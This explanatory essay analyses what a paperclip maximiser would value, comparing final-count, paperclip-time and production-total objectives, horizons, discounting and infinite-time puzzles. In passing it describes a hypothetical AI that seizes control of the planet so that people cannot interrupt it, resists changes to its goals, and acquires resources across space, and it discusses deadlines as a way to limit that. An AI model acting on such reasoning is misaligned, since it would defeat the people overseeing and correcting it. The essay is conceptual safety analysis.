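# Would a paperclip maximiser care if its paperclips were destroyed?

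## What a paperclip maximiser is said to maximise

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent whose only final goal concerns paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about advanced artificial intelligence, in which an agent could be extremely capable and use all of its capability for something that people regard as almost worthless. Most accounts focus on what the agent would do to everything that is not yet a paperclip, and cover little about the paperclips themselves. If somebody melted down a million of them, would that be a loss by the agent's own standard, and would the agent have acted to prevent it?

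The answer depends on what the agent counts. If its goal is the number of paperclips in existence at some final date, destroying some matters only as far as it lowers that final number. If its goal is the number at each moment, added up over time, every moment without those paperclips leaves the total lower than it would have been. If its goal is the number ever made, the destroyed paperclips still count, so the total doesn't change. The standard descriptions of the thought experiment include wording that suggests each of these goals, and their writers rarely had a reason to choose between them.

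### Origin and purpose

The best-known early text is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would have humanlike motives. He wrote that its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it might resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers who make a serious mistake in designing the goal system, and whose machine then turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

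*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the two theses that the paperclip maximiser now usually illustrates. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent agent need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, including staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources. A paperclip maximiser is intelligent despite its absurd goal, and it has as much use for energy, raw materials and better technology as an agent with a nobler goal.

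It is less clear who first thought of the idea. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, has a wiki entry on it, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, has a copy. In the revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, editors first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations around 2003 between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and finally a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list.

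The change of title from paperclips to squiggles reflects a disagreement about what the story is meant to show. Many readers thought it was about a badly worded order, in which people tell a machine to make paperclips and it obeys without limit. Specialists call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant to illustrate an inner alignment failure. In that version, people give the system some other goal, but its internal processes produce one that looks completely arbitrary from outside, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes. The evidence that he intended this is his own later statement, and Bostrom's example of programmers with a faulty goal system is closer to the popular version.

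How to settle what the agent counts depends on where its goal came from. Somebody who orders paperclips presumably wants to use them, and a reader could argue from that purpose that destroyed ones should not count. But if the goal arose by accident inside a system, no one intended it, so whether it concerns shapes that exist or shapes the system has produced would depend only on the system itself.

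### Goals, utility and time

An agent values something terminally, or as a final goal, when it values the thing for its own sake. It values something instrumentally when the thing only helps to bring about something else. For an office worker, a paperclip has instrumental value because it holds papers together. Keith Henson took this ordinary view of paperclips in an exchange on the SL4 mailing list, and Yudkowsky (2004) quoted and answered him in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Henson supposed that a paperclip-making AI might start to think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers and finally reconsider whether to stick papers together at all. Each step makes sense for an agent whose terminal value is orderly documents. A paperclip maximiser terminally values the paperclips themselves, so a report cover has value to it only if it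 leads to more paperclips, however well it holds papers together.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent choosing by it prefers higher expected numbers. "Prefers" here describes a ranking and implies no feeling. The word "expected" matters because an agent seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given the action, and adds up the results:

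expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Suppose one action yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another yields either 300 or none, depending on a fair coin toss. If utility is the number of paperclips, the first action has an expected utility of 100 and the second 150, so the agent chooses the second. If utility is instead the square root of that number, the expected utilities are 10 and about 8.7, so the agent chooses the first. Both agents prefer more paperclips to fewer when the outcome is certain, but only the first agent, which is the one writers normally have in mind, maximises the expected number of paperclips.

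Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment and mathematics, describes an agent that, when choosing between two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The agent may overlook options or predict badly and still be a paperclip maximiser, because it is defined by how it compares the options it does consider.

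An agent that maximises expected utility can also keep working after it has apparently reached its goal. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be quite certain that it counted correctly or that all 32 meet the specification. A test raises the probability of success slightly, and each further test raises it by less, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility. The agent would have some reason to look after its paperclips if "make" means that 32 must exist, but much less if it means that the agent must have produced 32 at some point.

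The goal of maximising paperclips is ambiguous about time. A state is a description of the world at one moment, including how many paperclips there are. A history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states from start to finish. Two very different histories can end in the same state. For example, a thousand paperclips might exist for a century in one history and appear only on the last afternoon in the other. The horizon, written T, is the last moment that the utility function takes into account, which may be next Friday or the end of the universe. A utility function can depend only on the state at the horizon, or it can also depend on the history leading up to it.

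### The competing wordings

Bostrom's wording in 2003, "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and "the manufacturing of paperclips", is weak evidence that the agent maximises the number of paperclips ever made, a total that destroying paperclips would not reduce. Both phrases literally describe an activity, but Bostrom needed only an arbitrary goal. In 2012 he mentioned paperclips alongside counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. The factories in his scenario don't settle the question either, because an agent that valued having paperclips would also need factories.

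By 2012 the goal had become to maximise "the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone". An agent's future lightcone is the region of space and time that anything leaving the agent now could reach without travelling faster than light. The region covers all later times, so a paperclip that exists on Monday and melts on Tuesday still lies within it. If each paperclip in the region counts once, however briefly it lasts, the total equals the number that exist at the start plus the number made later. The agent cannot change the number that exist at the start, so it would make the same choices as an agent that maximises the total number of paperclips produced. Bostrom does not say that this is what he means, and a reader could as easily take him to mean the number of paperclips that the agent ends up with.

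Other wordings refer more plainly to existence. Arbital's definition opens with the action that leads to "the greatest number of paperclips existing", and the opening of LessWrong's entry refers to the number of paperclip-shaped squiggles "in the universe". The number of things that exist can change over time, so these phrases are incomplete without a date. The obvious date is the end, which gives a final count. A commenter on CronoDAS's LessWrong post *Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers* (2011) did supply a date. Writing in the character of a paperclip maximiser, the commenter put the highest value on the number of paperclips at the universe's "quasi-steady-state", the point after which the number will not significantly change. The commenter also gave longer-lasting paperclips extra credit, so this is not purely a final count, but added that there is no need to make the distinction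 in normal existence.

The LessWrong wiki also brings in ownership. Its older version, *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the agent the goal of maximising the number of paperclips "in its collection", and says it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or begin to manufacture them. Buying or selling a paperclip changes the size of the collection but not the number of paperclips in the world. The newer entry keeps the collection but changes its contents to molecular squiggles. It also says the agent will not revise its goal because this would lead to fewer paperclips "being made in the future", which refers to production. A single entry thus refers to what the universe contains, what the agent holds and what gets made.

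Whether an agent counts only the paperclips it owns is separate from when it counts them. An agent that counts only its own collection could count it at the end, count it at every moment, or count every paperclip that ever entered it. The definitions below count all paperclips, whoever holds them.

In the second sentence of Arbital's definition, each paperclip adds to the agent's utility in proportion to how many seconds it lasts, counted until the end of the universe. One paperclip that lasts an hour contributes as much as sixty that last a minute each. This quantity is paperclip-time, measured in paperclip-seconds. An earlier revision, preserved on the Alignment Forum (2015), began the sentence with "Specifically" instead of "Or in more detail", so it was evidently meant as a more precise statement of the opening phrase. But the agent with the most paperclip-seconds need not be the one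 with the most paperclips at the end. The formula is the most exact of these wordings and so a good reference point, though people who use the term elsewhere need not follow it.

This imprecision doesn't weaken the original arguments. In each of these senses, the goal is equally strange and gives the agent reason to gather matter and energy. The differences between them matter when existing paperclips are at risk.

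### Three objectives in symbols

Divide the time up to the horizon into periods numbered 1 to T. Let N_t be the number of paperclips in existence at the end of period t, and N_0 the number at the start. During period t, p_t new paperclips come into existence and d_t existing ones cease to exist, whether through fire, rust or recycling. Then

N_t = N_(t−1) + p_t − d_t

and the three objectives are:

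- final count: N_T
- paperclip-time: N_1 + N_2 + … + N_T
- production total: p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T

The unit of paperclip-time here is the paperclip-period, and shorter periods bring it closer to Arbital's paperclip-second. The final count depends only on the final state, whereas paperclip-time and total production are sums over the whole history. The production total does not include d_t.

Consider two possible histories, each lasting three periods and starting with no paperclips. In history A, the agent immediately makes ten paperclips and keeps them for two periods, then a fire destroys eight in the third. In history B, it makes none for two periods and six in the third.

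| | Made in periods 1, 2, 3 | Destroyed in periods 1, 2, 3 | In existence after periods 1, 2, 3 | Final count | Paperclip-time | Production total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8 | 10, 10, 2 | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| History B | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the final count prefers B, by six to two. An agent that maximises paperclip-time prefers A, by 22 to six, and so does one that maximises the production total, by ten to six. Adding up how long each paperclip lasts, as Arbital's wording suggests, also gives 22, because two paperclips last for three periods each and eight last for two (6 + 16).

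History A ranks above history B on both paperclip-time and the production total, but for different reasons, and a small change to B makes the two rankings differ. Suppose the agent in B makes twelve paperclips in the third period and a fire destroys six of them before the period ends. Six still exist at the end, so B's final count and paperclip-time stay at six. B's production total rises to twelve, so B now ranks above A, which has ten, on that measure. A still ranks higher on paperclip-time by a wide margin.

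The final count equals the starting stock, plus everything made, minus everything destroyed. If two histories start with the same stock and lose the same number of paperclips, the final count and the production total rank them alike. Paperclip-time can rank them differently, because it also depends on when paperclips are made and destroyed. Suppose there are three periods and no paperclips are destroyed. Ten paperclips made in the first period give 30 paperclip-periods, while eleven made in the third give only 11, even though the second history has the higher final count and production total.

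## The view that only the final number of paperclips matters

The final count is the easiest of the three objectives to state. Judging how well the agent has done requires only the date of the horizon and the number of paperclips that exist then, not a record of when each one was made or how many were destroyed. The final count also fits the ordinary idea of a goal as an outcome somebody is trying to bring about, with everything earlier as a means to it.

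Competitive games have the same structure. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter represents a game such as chess as a fixed number of moves followed by a value for the result, in the simplest case 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Losing a queen halfway through matters only if it makes a win less likely, and a good player will sometimes give up the queen to win the game. For an agent that maximises the final count, N_T, paperclips that exist before the horizon have only instrumental value, like pieces on the board or a reel of wire. This is easy to miss because the means and the end are both paperclips.

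One reason to count the paperclips at the end is that an agent that counted them earlier would not care what happened to them afterwards.

### What a loss costs

Suppose that a fire destroys k paperclips at the end of period t, when T − t periods remain. Suppose also that the agent has spare capacity, so that it can make up to s paperclips per period beyond those it was going to make anyway. By the horizon it can replace at most s(T − t) of the lost ones. If that is at least k, the final count is the same as it would have been without the fire. If not, the final count falls short by the difference:

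loss in final count = max(0, k − s(T − t))

If a fire destroys 100 paperclips and the agent can replace ten per period, the final number is unchanged when ten or more periods remain, 50 lower when five remain, and 100 lower at the horizon. More generally, if the agent loses k paperclips and can replace s per period, the loss doesn't reduce the final number as long as at least k/s periods remain. After that point, each period the fire is delayed lowers the final number by another s, until the horizon.

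If machine time were the only limit on production, a maximiser would presumably run every machine all the time. Then s would be zero, and every loss would lower the final count by the full k, however early it came. The maximiser has spare capacity when something else sets the limit, most likely metal. If it has enough machines to turn all the metal within reach into paperclips well before the horizon, some of those machines will later stand idle. They can often remake paperclips destroyed in an early fire, because the fire leaves the metal behind. But if somebody launches the paperclips into space, beyond recovery, the agent has nothing to remake them from, and the final count drops by k whether this happens in the first period or the last.

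The formula also assumes that the agent knows how many paperclips it will be able to replace. Suppose it loses 100 and thinks it equally likely that it will be able to replace up to 50 or up to 150. Its expected loss is 25, even though it could replace 100 on average, because it would end up 50 short in the first case and only break even in the second. An agent that is unsure of its future supplies therefore has some reason to guard its paperclips even when the horizon is far away.

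The same calculation determines how many resources the agent would use to guard its paperclips. If a sprinkler system lowers the probability of a fire by one tenth, it is worth at most a tenth of the loss the fire would cause, measured in final paperclips. Early on, that may be less than the number of paperclips the agent could make from the pipes, but shortly before the horizon the system could easily be worth installing.

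### Why the agent would destroy its own paperclips

N_T depends on how many paperclips exist at the horizon, not which ones, so an agent with this goal has no attachment to particular paperclips. It would exchange any paperclip for another that was as likely to last until the horizon, and it would give up a thousand today for a guaranteed thousand and one at the end. It also wouldn't care whether a vandal or the agent itself destroyed them.

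It would often have reason to do so itself. Suppose that building a machine takes the metal of m paperclips. The machine then makes r paperclips per period from wire that would otherwise go unused, and when the agent scraps it at the end, the parts yield another q paperclips. If the machine starts work at time t, building it raises the final count when

r(T − t) + q > m

When the horizon is far off, almost any working machine meets this condition. If scrapping recovers all the metal, q equals m, and the machine has to make only one paperclip to be worth building. An agent with a warehouse full of paperclips and a long time left would therefore melt many of them down for machinery, provided it had no easier source of metal.

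Shortly before the horizon, the agent would scrap the machines as well. It can recover the metal at any time, so it would keep each machine running as long as there was still time to turn the parts into paperclips. The condition above ignores the time this takes. If it takes c periods, the agent gives up rc paperclips of output to gain q, so scrapping the machine is worthwhile when q is greater than rc. If the agent can't dismantle every machine at once, it would generally start with the slowest, because stopping them early loses the least output. A few tools would probably remain, because something has to dismantle the last machine. Such an agent might own a lot of equipment and very few paperclips for most of its history, then make nearly all of its paperclips shortly before the horizon.

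Bostrom's account of resource acquisition helps show how large this investment could be. He argues that an agent able to build self-replicating space probes could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe by launching a single successful one. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to do this, because it could use the extra resources to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it. Similarly, an agent that cares only about what exists at one moment still has reason to make use of all the time before it.

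### Choosing the horizon

Everything so far depends on T, and the view is weakest on how to choose it.

A fixed date makes the goal clear but leads to odd behaviour. If the date is noon next Friday, the agent would try to put out a fire at 11:59 but would have no reason to put out one that started at 12:01. An agent with such a goal could still be intelligent. Bostrom discusses a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this is irrational, but he argues that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

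Fixing a date also requires somebody to know the right one. Hutter says that an agent with a known lifetime should simply plan for that lifetime, but that people seldom know it in advance, since how long they run an agent often depends on how well it performs. Suppose, then, that an agent values the final count but doesn't know when the horizon will come and can't influence it. Its expected utility is

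P(T = 1) × N_1 + P(T = 2) × N_2 + …

where P(T = 1) is the probability that the horizon falls at the end of the first period, and so on. The number of paperclips at every possible horizon now counts for something. If each period up to some latest date is equally likely to be the last, the expected final count is just paperclip-time divided by the number of periods. This agent values only the final count, yet it ranks its plans exactly as an agent that maximises paperclip-time would. It also loses something from an early fire, because the horizon might come before it has replaced the paperclips.

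The end of the universe may seem a less arbitrary time to count. Because it is so far off, a fire this century would not matter to the agent as long as the metal survived and the agent expected to have spare time and energy to remake the paperclips. Bostrom expects colonisation to stop when the accelerating expansion of space puts all remaining matter out of reach, and the agent could then work out how many paperclips its matter and energy allow. The commenter who proposed counting at the universe's "quasi-steady-state" had a similar date in mind. But the universe might go on after that, and the paperclips might slowly decay. If every plan eventually leaves no paperclips, a count at the end gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan to another.

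### When there is no last moment

If time never ends, there is no N_T. The obvious replacement is the number that N_t settles at in the long run. Suppose the agent can reach only a fixed amount of metal. Turning it all into paperclips this year leads to the same long-run number as doing so in a million years, so the agent has no reason to start in any particular year. If it can gather more metal by waiting, it has a reason to wait every year. But if it never starts, it will make no paperclips.

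The philosopher John L. Pollock published a puzzle with this structure in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes it. Pollock imagines a bottle of EverBetter Wine that "continues to get better forever" and asks when we should drink it. Whatever day we pick, the next day would be better, but a person who always waits never drinks the wine. Drinking the wine corresponds to the paperclip maximiser turning its machines and metal into paperclips.

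Hutter ran into the problem while developing AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and maximises its expected total reward. In his example, n days of work earn n² days off, so ten days of work earn a hundred days off. The agent gets a reward of 0 for each working day and 1 for each day off. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for ten days and then rest for a hundred, for a total of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only about 73. But if the agent lives for ever, it can always get a longer holiday by working longer first, so it never stops working and its total reward is 0. This agent adds up rewards over time, so endless deferral is not limited to agents that value only the final count.

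An agent doesn't have to be immortal to behave like this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir that is always worth more if the agent taps it later. If the agent believes its horizon is infinite, it never taps the reservoir and keeps spending resources to maintain it.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) argue in *Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg* that in cases of this general kind, agents whose preferences have no obvious defect can fall victim to a money pump, a series of choices that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Bartha and colleagues attribute this to what they call discontinuity at infinity. In the paperclip case, each extra year of waiting gives a better result, but waiting for ever, the limit of those plans, gives the worst result.

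The agent might solve this by committing to a start date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) surveys philosophers, including Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who argue that it can be rational to stick to a plan even when one currently prefers to depart from it. An agent that planned to start in year 1,000 and kept to the plan would do far better than one that waited for ever. But this doesn't explain why it should have chosen year 1,000 when 1,001 would have been better.

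That makes the problem harder than Warren Quinn's self-torturer, another case in the same entry. Every week the self-torturer can accept $10,000 to raise an electric current by an amount too small to feel, but he can never permanently lower it again. If he always accepts, he ends up in excruciating pain. His preferences form a loop, since he prefers each setting to the one before but prefers the first setting to the last. He should plausibly stop somewhere in the middle. The paperclip maximiser's preferences contain no loop, and every later starting date is better than the one before. It could settle for a date that is good enough, but it would then knowingly choose a plan when a better one was available, which a strict maximiser doesn't do.

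A risk that time will run out can sometimes end the waiting. Suppose that the agent's metal and machinery grow by a fraction g each period, that it survives each period with probability γ, and that it plans to convert everything at once. Waiting one more period multiplies the eventual number of paperclips by 1 + g but multiplies the chance of getting them by γ, so waiting is worthwhile as long as γ(1 + g) is more than 1. With five per cent growth and a one per cent risk of failure, the agent keeps waiting. But growth probably can't stay at five per cent. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within the agent's reach grows at most with roughly the cube of time, and its proportional growth per period shrinks towards zero. If the risk stays the same, the agent will eventually do better to make its paperclips than to keep waiting.

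Hutter is not satisfied with such solutions, because a survival probability brings in a time scale that is as arbitrary as a fixed date. As the probability approaches 1, the original problem returns. Maximising the average reward per period doesn't help either, because no finite stretch of time affects an average over infinite time. An agent could waste its first million years without lowering its score. He suggests that a very large but simply defined horizon might be enough, but he isn't sure whether the choice of horizon will be a marginal issue or a central one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a specified time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, so somebody else has to choose the period over which AIXI pursues its goal.

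### Goals with a deadline

If caring about the distant future gives an agent reason to take over everything within reach, its designers might give it a short deadline instead. An agent that values only the number of paperclips in existence on 31 December this year has no reason to build a machine that will take until next March to make up for the resources used to build it, or to launch a probe that will take a thousand years to reach another star. Bostrom notes that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may not find it worthwhile to invest in more, and a short deadline puts more agents in that position. The protection this gives depends on how fast the agent can work. A very capable agent might do a lot of damage by December, so its designers might also limit its goal to a million paperclips this year.

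Limiting the number of paperclips without setting a deadline achieves much less. Suppose an agent's goal is to make ten paperclips and then stop, with no penalty for taking longer. If it thinks people might interrupt it, and that it would be more certain of success after taking control of the planet, it has reason to take control first and make the paperclips much later. If its goal is instead to make them as soon as possible, it no longer has this reason to delay, but it may still want to check its work afterwards.

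The over-verification objection is based on such checking. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips can always raise its probability of success slightly by testing them again. An agent with a million paperclips for this year could likewise keep recounting them and turn more and more of the world into counting equipment.

The best reply is that a recount has instrumental value only if its result could change what the agent does. In a note, Bostrom defines the value of information as the difference between the expected value of the best decisions made with the information and without it, so information that will never affect a decision has no value. In December, a recount might reveal a shortage in time for the agent to make more paperclips. Its value is the probability that this will happen, multiplied by the gain from correcting the shortage, minus the value of the resources used in counting. In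 January, nothing can change the number of paperclips that existed on 31 December, so the gain from a recount is zero even if the agent failed.

This reply assumes that the agent values the paperclips and not its certainty about them. Bostrom mentions a similar condition, that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake. If the designers had made certainty the goal, the agent would have as much reason to recount in January as in December.

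A weaker form of the objection may still hold. The agent can't be completely sure that the deadline has passed, because its clock might be wrong or its memories false. Once the year is over it has nothing else to gain, so even a tiny chance that a recount is still useful could be enough to keep it counting. But this is true only if counting doesn't reduce the agent's utility, and Bostrom's claim about the 32 paperclips depends on the same condition. If the designers subtracted a little utility for each unit of energy or matter used, the agent would stop once the expected gain from the next recount fell below the penalty for doing it. They would still have to make the penalty large enough to stop pointless recounting but small enough that the agent made the paperclips.

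A goal that repeats, such as having a million new paperclips every year, gives the agent a reason to limit recounting even without any such adjustment. Resources used to recount this year's paperclips aren't available for next year's. Turning the planet into counting equipment could also cause an accident or provoke people into shutting the agent down, and either is probably more likely than an error that has survived thousands of recounts. The drawback is that the agent again has a long horizon. Because it values each future year's million, it has reason to secure metal and energy for centuries.

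To avoid this, the designers could replace the goal every January, so that in December the agent placed no value on next year's paperclips. Bostrom argues that agents generally have reason to resist changes to their final goals, but this agent would no longer have that reason once the year ended, because nothing that happened in January could affect December's count. If the goal were as many paperclips as possible instead of a million, the agent would also have reason to break up its machines every December, and its owners would have to build new ones in January.

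## The view that every moment of a paperclip's existence matters

An agent that maximises paperclip-time, the quantity in the detailed version of Arbital's definition, doesn't have to choose a single moment to count its paperclips. A thousand paperclips that exist for a century contribute 100,000 paperclip-years, but they contribute less than one if they exist only for the last afternoon. An agent that maximises the final count would be indifferent between these histories. That seems odd for an agent that values paperclips for their own sake, because it is hard to see why a paperclip worth having at the end should be worth nothing the day before.

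The sum still has to stop somewhere, but the stopping point matters less. Moving the horizon from T to T + 1 could make the final count far higher or lower, whereas paperclip-time keeps all its existing terms and gains one more. If the horizon is noon on Friday, a fire that starts at 11:59 reduces the total very little, because each paperclip loses at most a minute.

An agent that values paperclip-time also values durability in itself. In *Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers*, CronoDAS asked whether one paperclip that lasts 10,000 years is better than 10,000 that each last a year. For this agent they are equally good, and a coating that doubles a paperclip's life is worth as much as a second paperclip. One commenter complained that they had no intuitions about how a paperclip maximiser should weigh longevity against number. Multiplying the two is a simple answer, but an agent could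 want paperclips without accepting it.

### What a fire costs

Suppose that a fire destroys k paperclips and that the agent replaces them all D periods later. For D periods there are k fewer paperclips than there would have been, so

loss in paperclip-time = kD

If the fire comes at the end of period t and the agent never replaces them, they are missing for the rest of the history:

loss in paperclip-time ≈ k(T − t)

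This is exact if the fire comes just after the count at the end of period t. If it comes just before the count, the loss is k higher.

To replace the paperclips in this sense, the agent has to reach the number it would have had without the fire. If it restores its old stock with wire and machine time that it would otherwise have used for additional paperclips, it remains permanently k short.

Replacement is usually gradual. In the earlier example, a fire destroys 100 paperclips and the agent can replace ten per period. The shortfall shrinks from 100 to zero over ten periods and averages 50, so the total loss is about 500 paperclip-periods. The table compares this with the loss in final count, and with a fire after which the agent can't replace any paperclips.

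| Periods left after the fire | Final count, ten replaced per period | Paperclip-time, ten replaced per period | Final count, none replaced | Paperclip-time, none replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 375 | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An early fire that the agent can make good still costs paperclip-time, while a fire at the very end costs almost none.

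### What the agent has already gained

At the end of period t, paperclip-time consists of a part that is already fixed and a part that is still open:

(N_1 + … + N_t) + (N_(t+1) + … + N_T)

Later events cannot change the first bracket. A paperclip that has existed for 50 periods has contributed 50 paperclip-periods, and melting it down only prevents it from contributing more.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 paperclips throughout a history of 100 periods, for a total of 100,000 paperclip-periods. Permanently losing 100 of them after period 10 lowers the total by nine per cent. The same loss after period 90 lowers it by one per cent. Either loss would lower the final count by ten per cent.

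This affects which losses the agent would prevent. Suppose it can stop only one of two fires and can't replace the paperclips either one destroys. One would destroy 100 paperclips after period 10 and the other 500 after period 90. The early fire would eliminate 9,000 paperclip-periods and the late one 5,000, so the agent would stop the early fire, whereas an agent that maximises the final count would stop the late one.

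Even near the end, however, the agent may have just as much reason to protect its paperclips from fire. If it could use the same metal for either a sprinkler system or new paperclips, halving the remaining time would halve both what it stands to lose in a fire and what it would gain from the new paperclips, since they too would have less time to exist.

An agent that values every moment of a paperclip's existence would be less willing to melt its own paperclips for machinery than one that maximises the final count. Suppose it turns 100 paperclips into a machine that makes ten per period and has no scrap value. After ten periods it has 100 paperclips again, which is break-even for an agent that maximises the final count. But it has also lost about 500 paperclip-periods, which take another ten periods of surplus to make up, so the machine is worth building only if it runs for more than twenty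 periods.

If the agent can turn the machine back into 100 paperclips, it would do so about ten periods before the horizon instead of at the last moment. At that point, running the machine for one more period adds ten paperclips that last about ten periods each, but it also delays the 100 paperclips from the machine by one period, which cancels the gain.

### Discounting

So far, a paperclip-second in a million years has counted for as much as one today. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, designers usually give later rewards less weight. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe this as the field's most popular way of defining the best behaviour. The agent multiplies each period's number by a further power of a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1:

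N_now + γN_(one period later) + γ²N_(two periods later) + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a paperclip made now that lasts for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent makes the paperclip ten periods later, the agent loses the first ten terms, which add up to (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.6. The delayed paperclip is therefore worth about 90.4.

The same sums give the loss from a fire that destroys k everlasting paperclips. The agent loses about 9.6k if it replaces them after ten periods, and 100k if it never does. Measured at the time of the fire, the permanent loss is the same in any period, because there is no fixed horizon. Measured from today, the loss from a distant fire is much smaller. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) gives the example of discounting at one per cent per period, which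 leaves only about 37 per cent of the original weight after 100 periods. After 459 periods, all the remaining periods together are worth less than 1 of the original 100. Discounting therefore acts something like a horizon that arrives gradually.

Somebody still has to choose the discount factor, unless it follows from the agent's situation. If there is a one per cent chance in every period that everything will end, the expected undiscounted total is the same as a discounted total with a factor of 0.99. The commenter writing as a paperclip maximiser under CronoDAS's post took a similar view, claiming to have no intrinsic discount factor but to value a paperclip more if it could go to a safe place now than if it might go there in ten years. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant factor may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on what the agent does. It very likely does here,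 since an agent that can build a fireproof warehouse can lower the risk itself.

Without such a risk, discounting is harder to defend. Nakamura quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Ramsey was writing about people, and a paperclip maximiser has no duty of fairness to future generations. But paperclip-time was attractive because it treated all dates equally, and discounting favours the present.

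### If time never ends

Without discounting, a single everlasting paperclip contributes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows beyond any finite number, as does the total for a million such paperclips. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the endless streams 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … have the same standard sum, although the second is better at every moment. An agent that went by this sum would count no loss if a fire permanently destroyed half its everlasting paperclips.

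Arbital's count covers the lifetime of the universe, which avoids the problem if the agent knows that the universe will end by some date. But Ord shows that the expectation can be infinite even if the future is certain to be finite. Suppose the agent believes that the risk of everything ending is the same in each period, and that this risk is equally likely to be any number between zero and one per cent. A risk of h per period gives an expected duration of 1/h periods. The smallest risks give such long durations that the average over all the possible risks is infinite.

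An obvious remedy is to divide by the number of periods. With a fixed horizon this changes nothing, because the history with the most paperclip-time also has the highest average number of paperclips. Without a horizon, the agent can use the long-run average, the value that

(N_1 + N_2 + … + N_T) / T

approaches as T grows without limit. Mathematicians call it the Cesàro average. An agent with ten everlasting paperclips now scores ten and one with a million scores a million, so it can tell these histories apart.

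The long-run average number of paperclips is the same with or without a fire if the agent fully recovers. Suppose an agent has 1,000 paperclips, loses 900 in a fire and replaces them all at once a million periods later. The fire reduces the total by 900 million paperclip-periods. After ten million periods, the average is 90 lower than it would have been without the fire. After a billion, it is 0.9 lower, and in the limit the difference is zero.

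Nakamura states that if the numbers in a stream approach a limit, the long-run average equals that limit. In the paperclip case, the limit is the number at which N_t eventually settles, which was also the obvious replacement for the final count when there is no last moment. Therefore, although the objective of maximising average paperclips over all time refers to every moment, an agent with that objective would choose among histories in which the number settles just as an agent that values only the eventual number would.

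Researchers in control and reinforcement learning consider this a practical defect. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that averaging makes a system's transients (its behaviour before it settles) irrelevant, and calls policies chosen this way arguably unsuitable in practice. Dewanto and Gallagher likewise find the average insufficiently selective, because policies that earn different rewards along the way can tie for the best score.

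Discounting very slightly doesn't entirely avoid this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-period interruption reduces each paperclip's value by 9.6, which is 9.6 per cent of an everlasting paperclip's value. With 0.999, the loss rises to almost ten, but an everlasting paperclip is now worth 1,000, so the proportion falls to about one per cent. As the factor approaches 1, the loss approaches ten paperclip-periods and its share of the total approaches zero. If the agent multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ to keep it finite, the result approaches the long-run average wherever that average exists, as Nakamura also shows. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, found a related result for almost any pattern of discounting. As the starting date moves later, the discounted value of what is still to come approaches the long-run average, provided both have limits.

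Fires that keep happening do lower the long-run average. If a fire destroys all 1,000 paperclips every 100 periods, and the agent goes ten periods without any before replacing them all, the average is 900. Some histories have no long-run average. If the agent has one paperclip for one period, none for two, one for four, none for eight and so on, the running average swings between about a third and two thirds.

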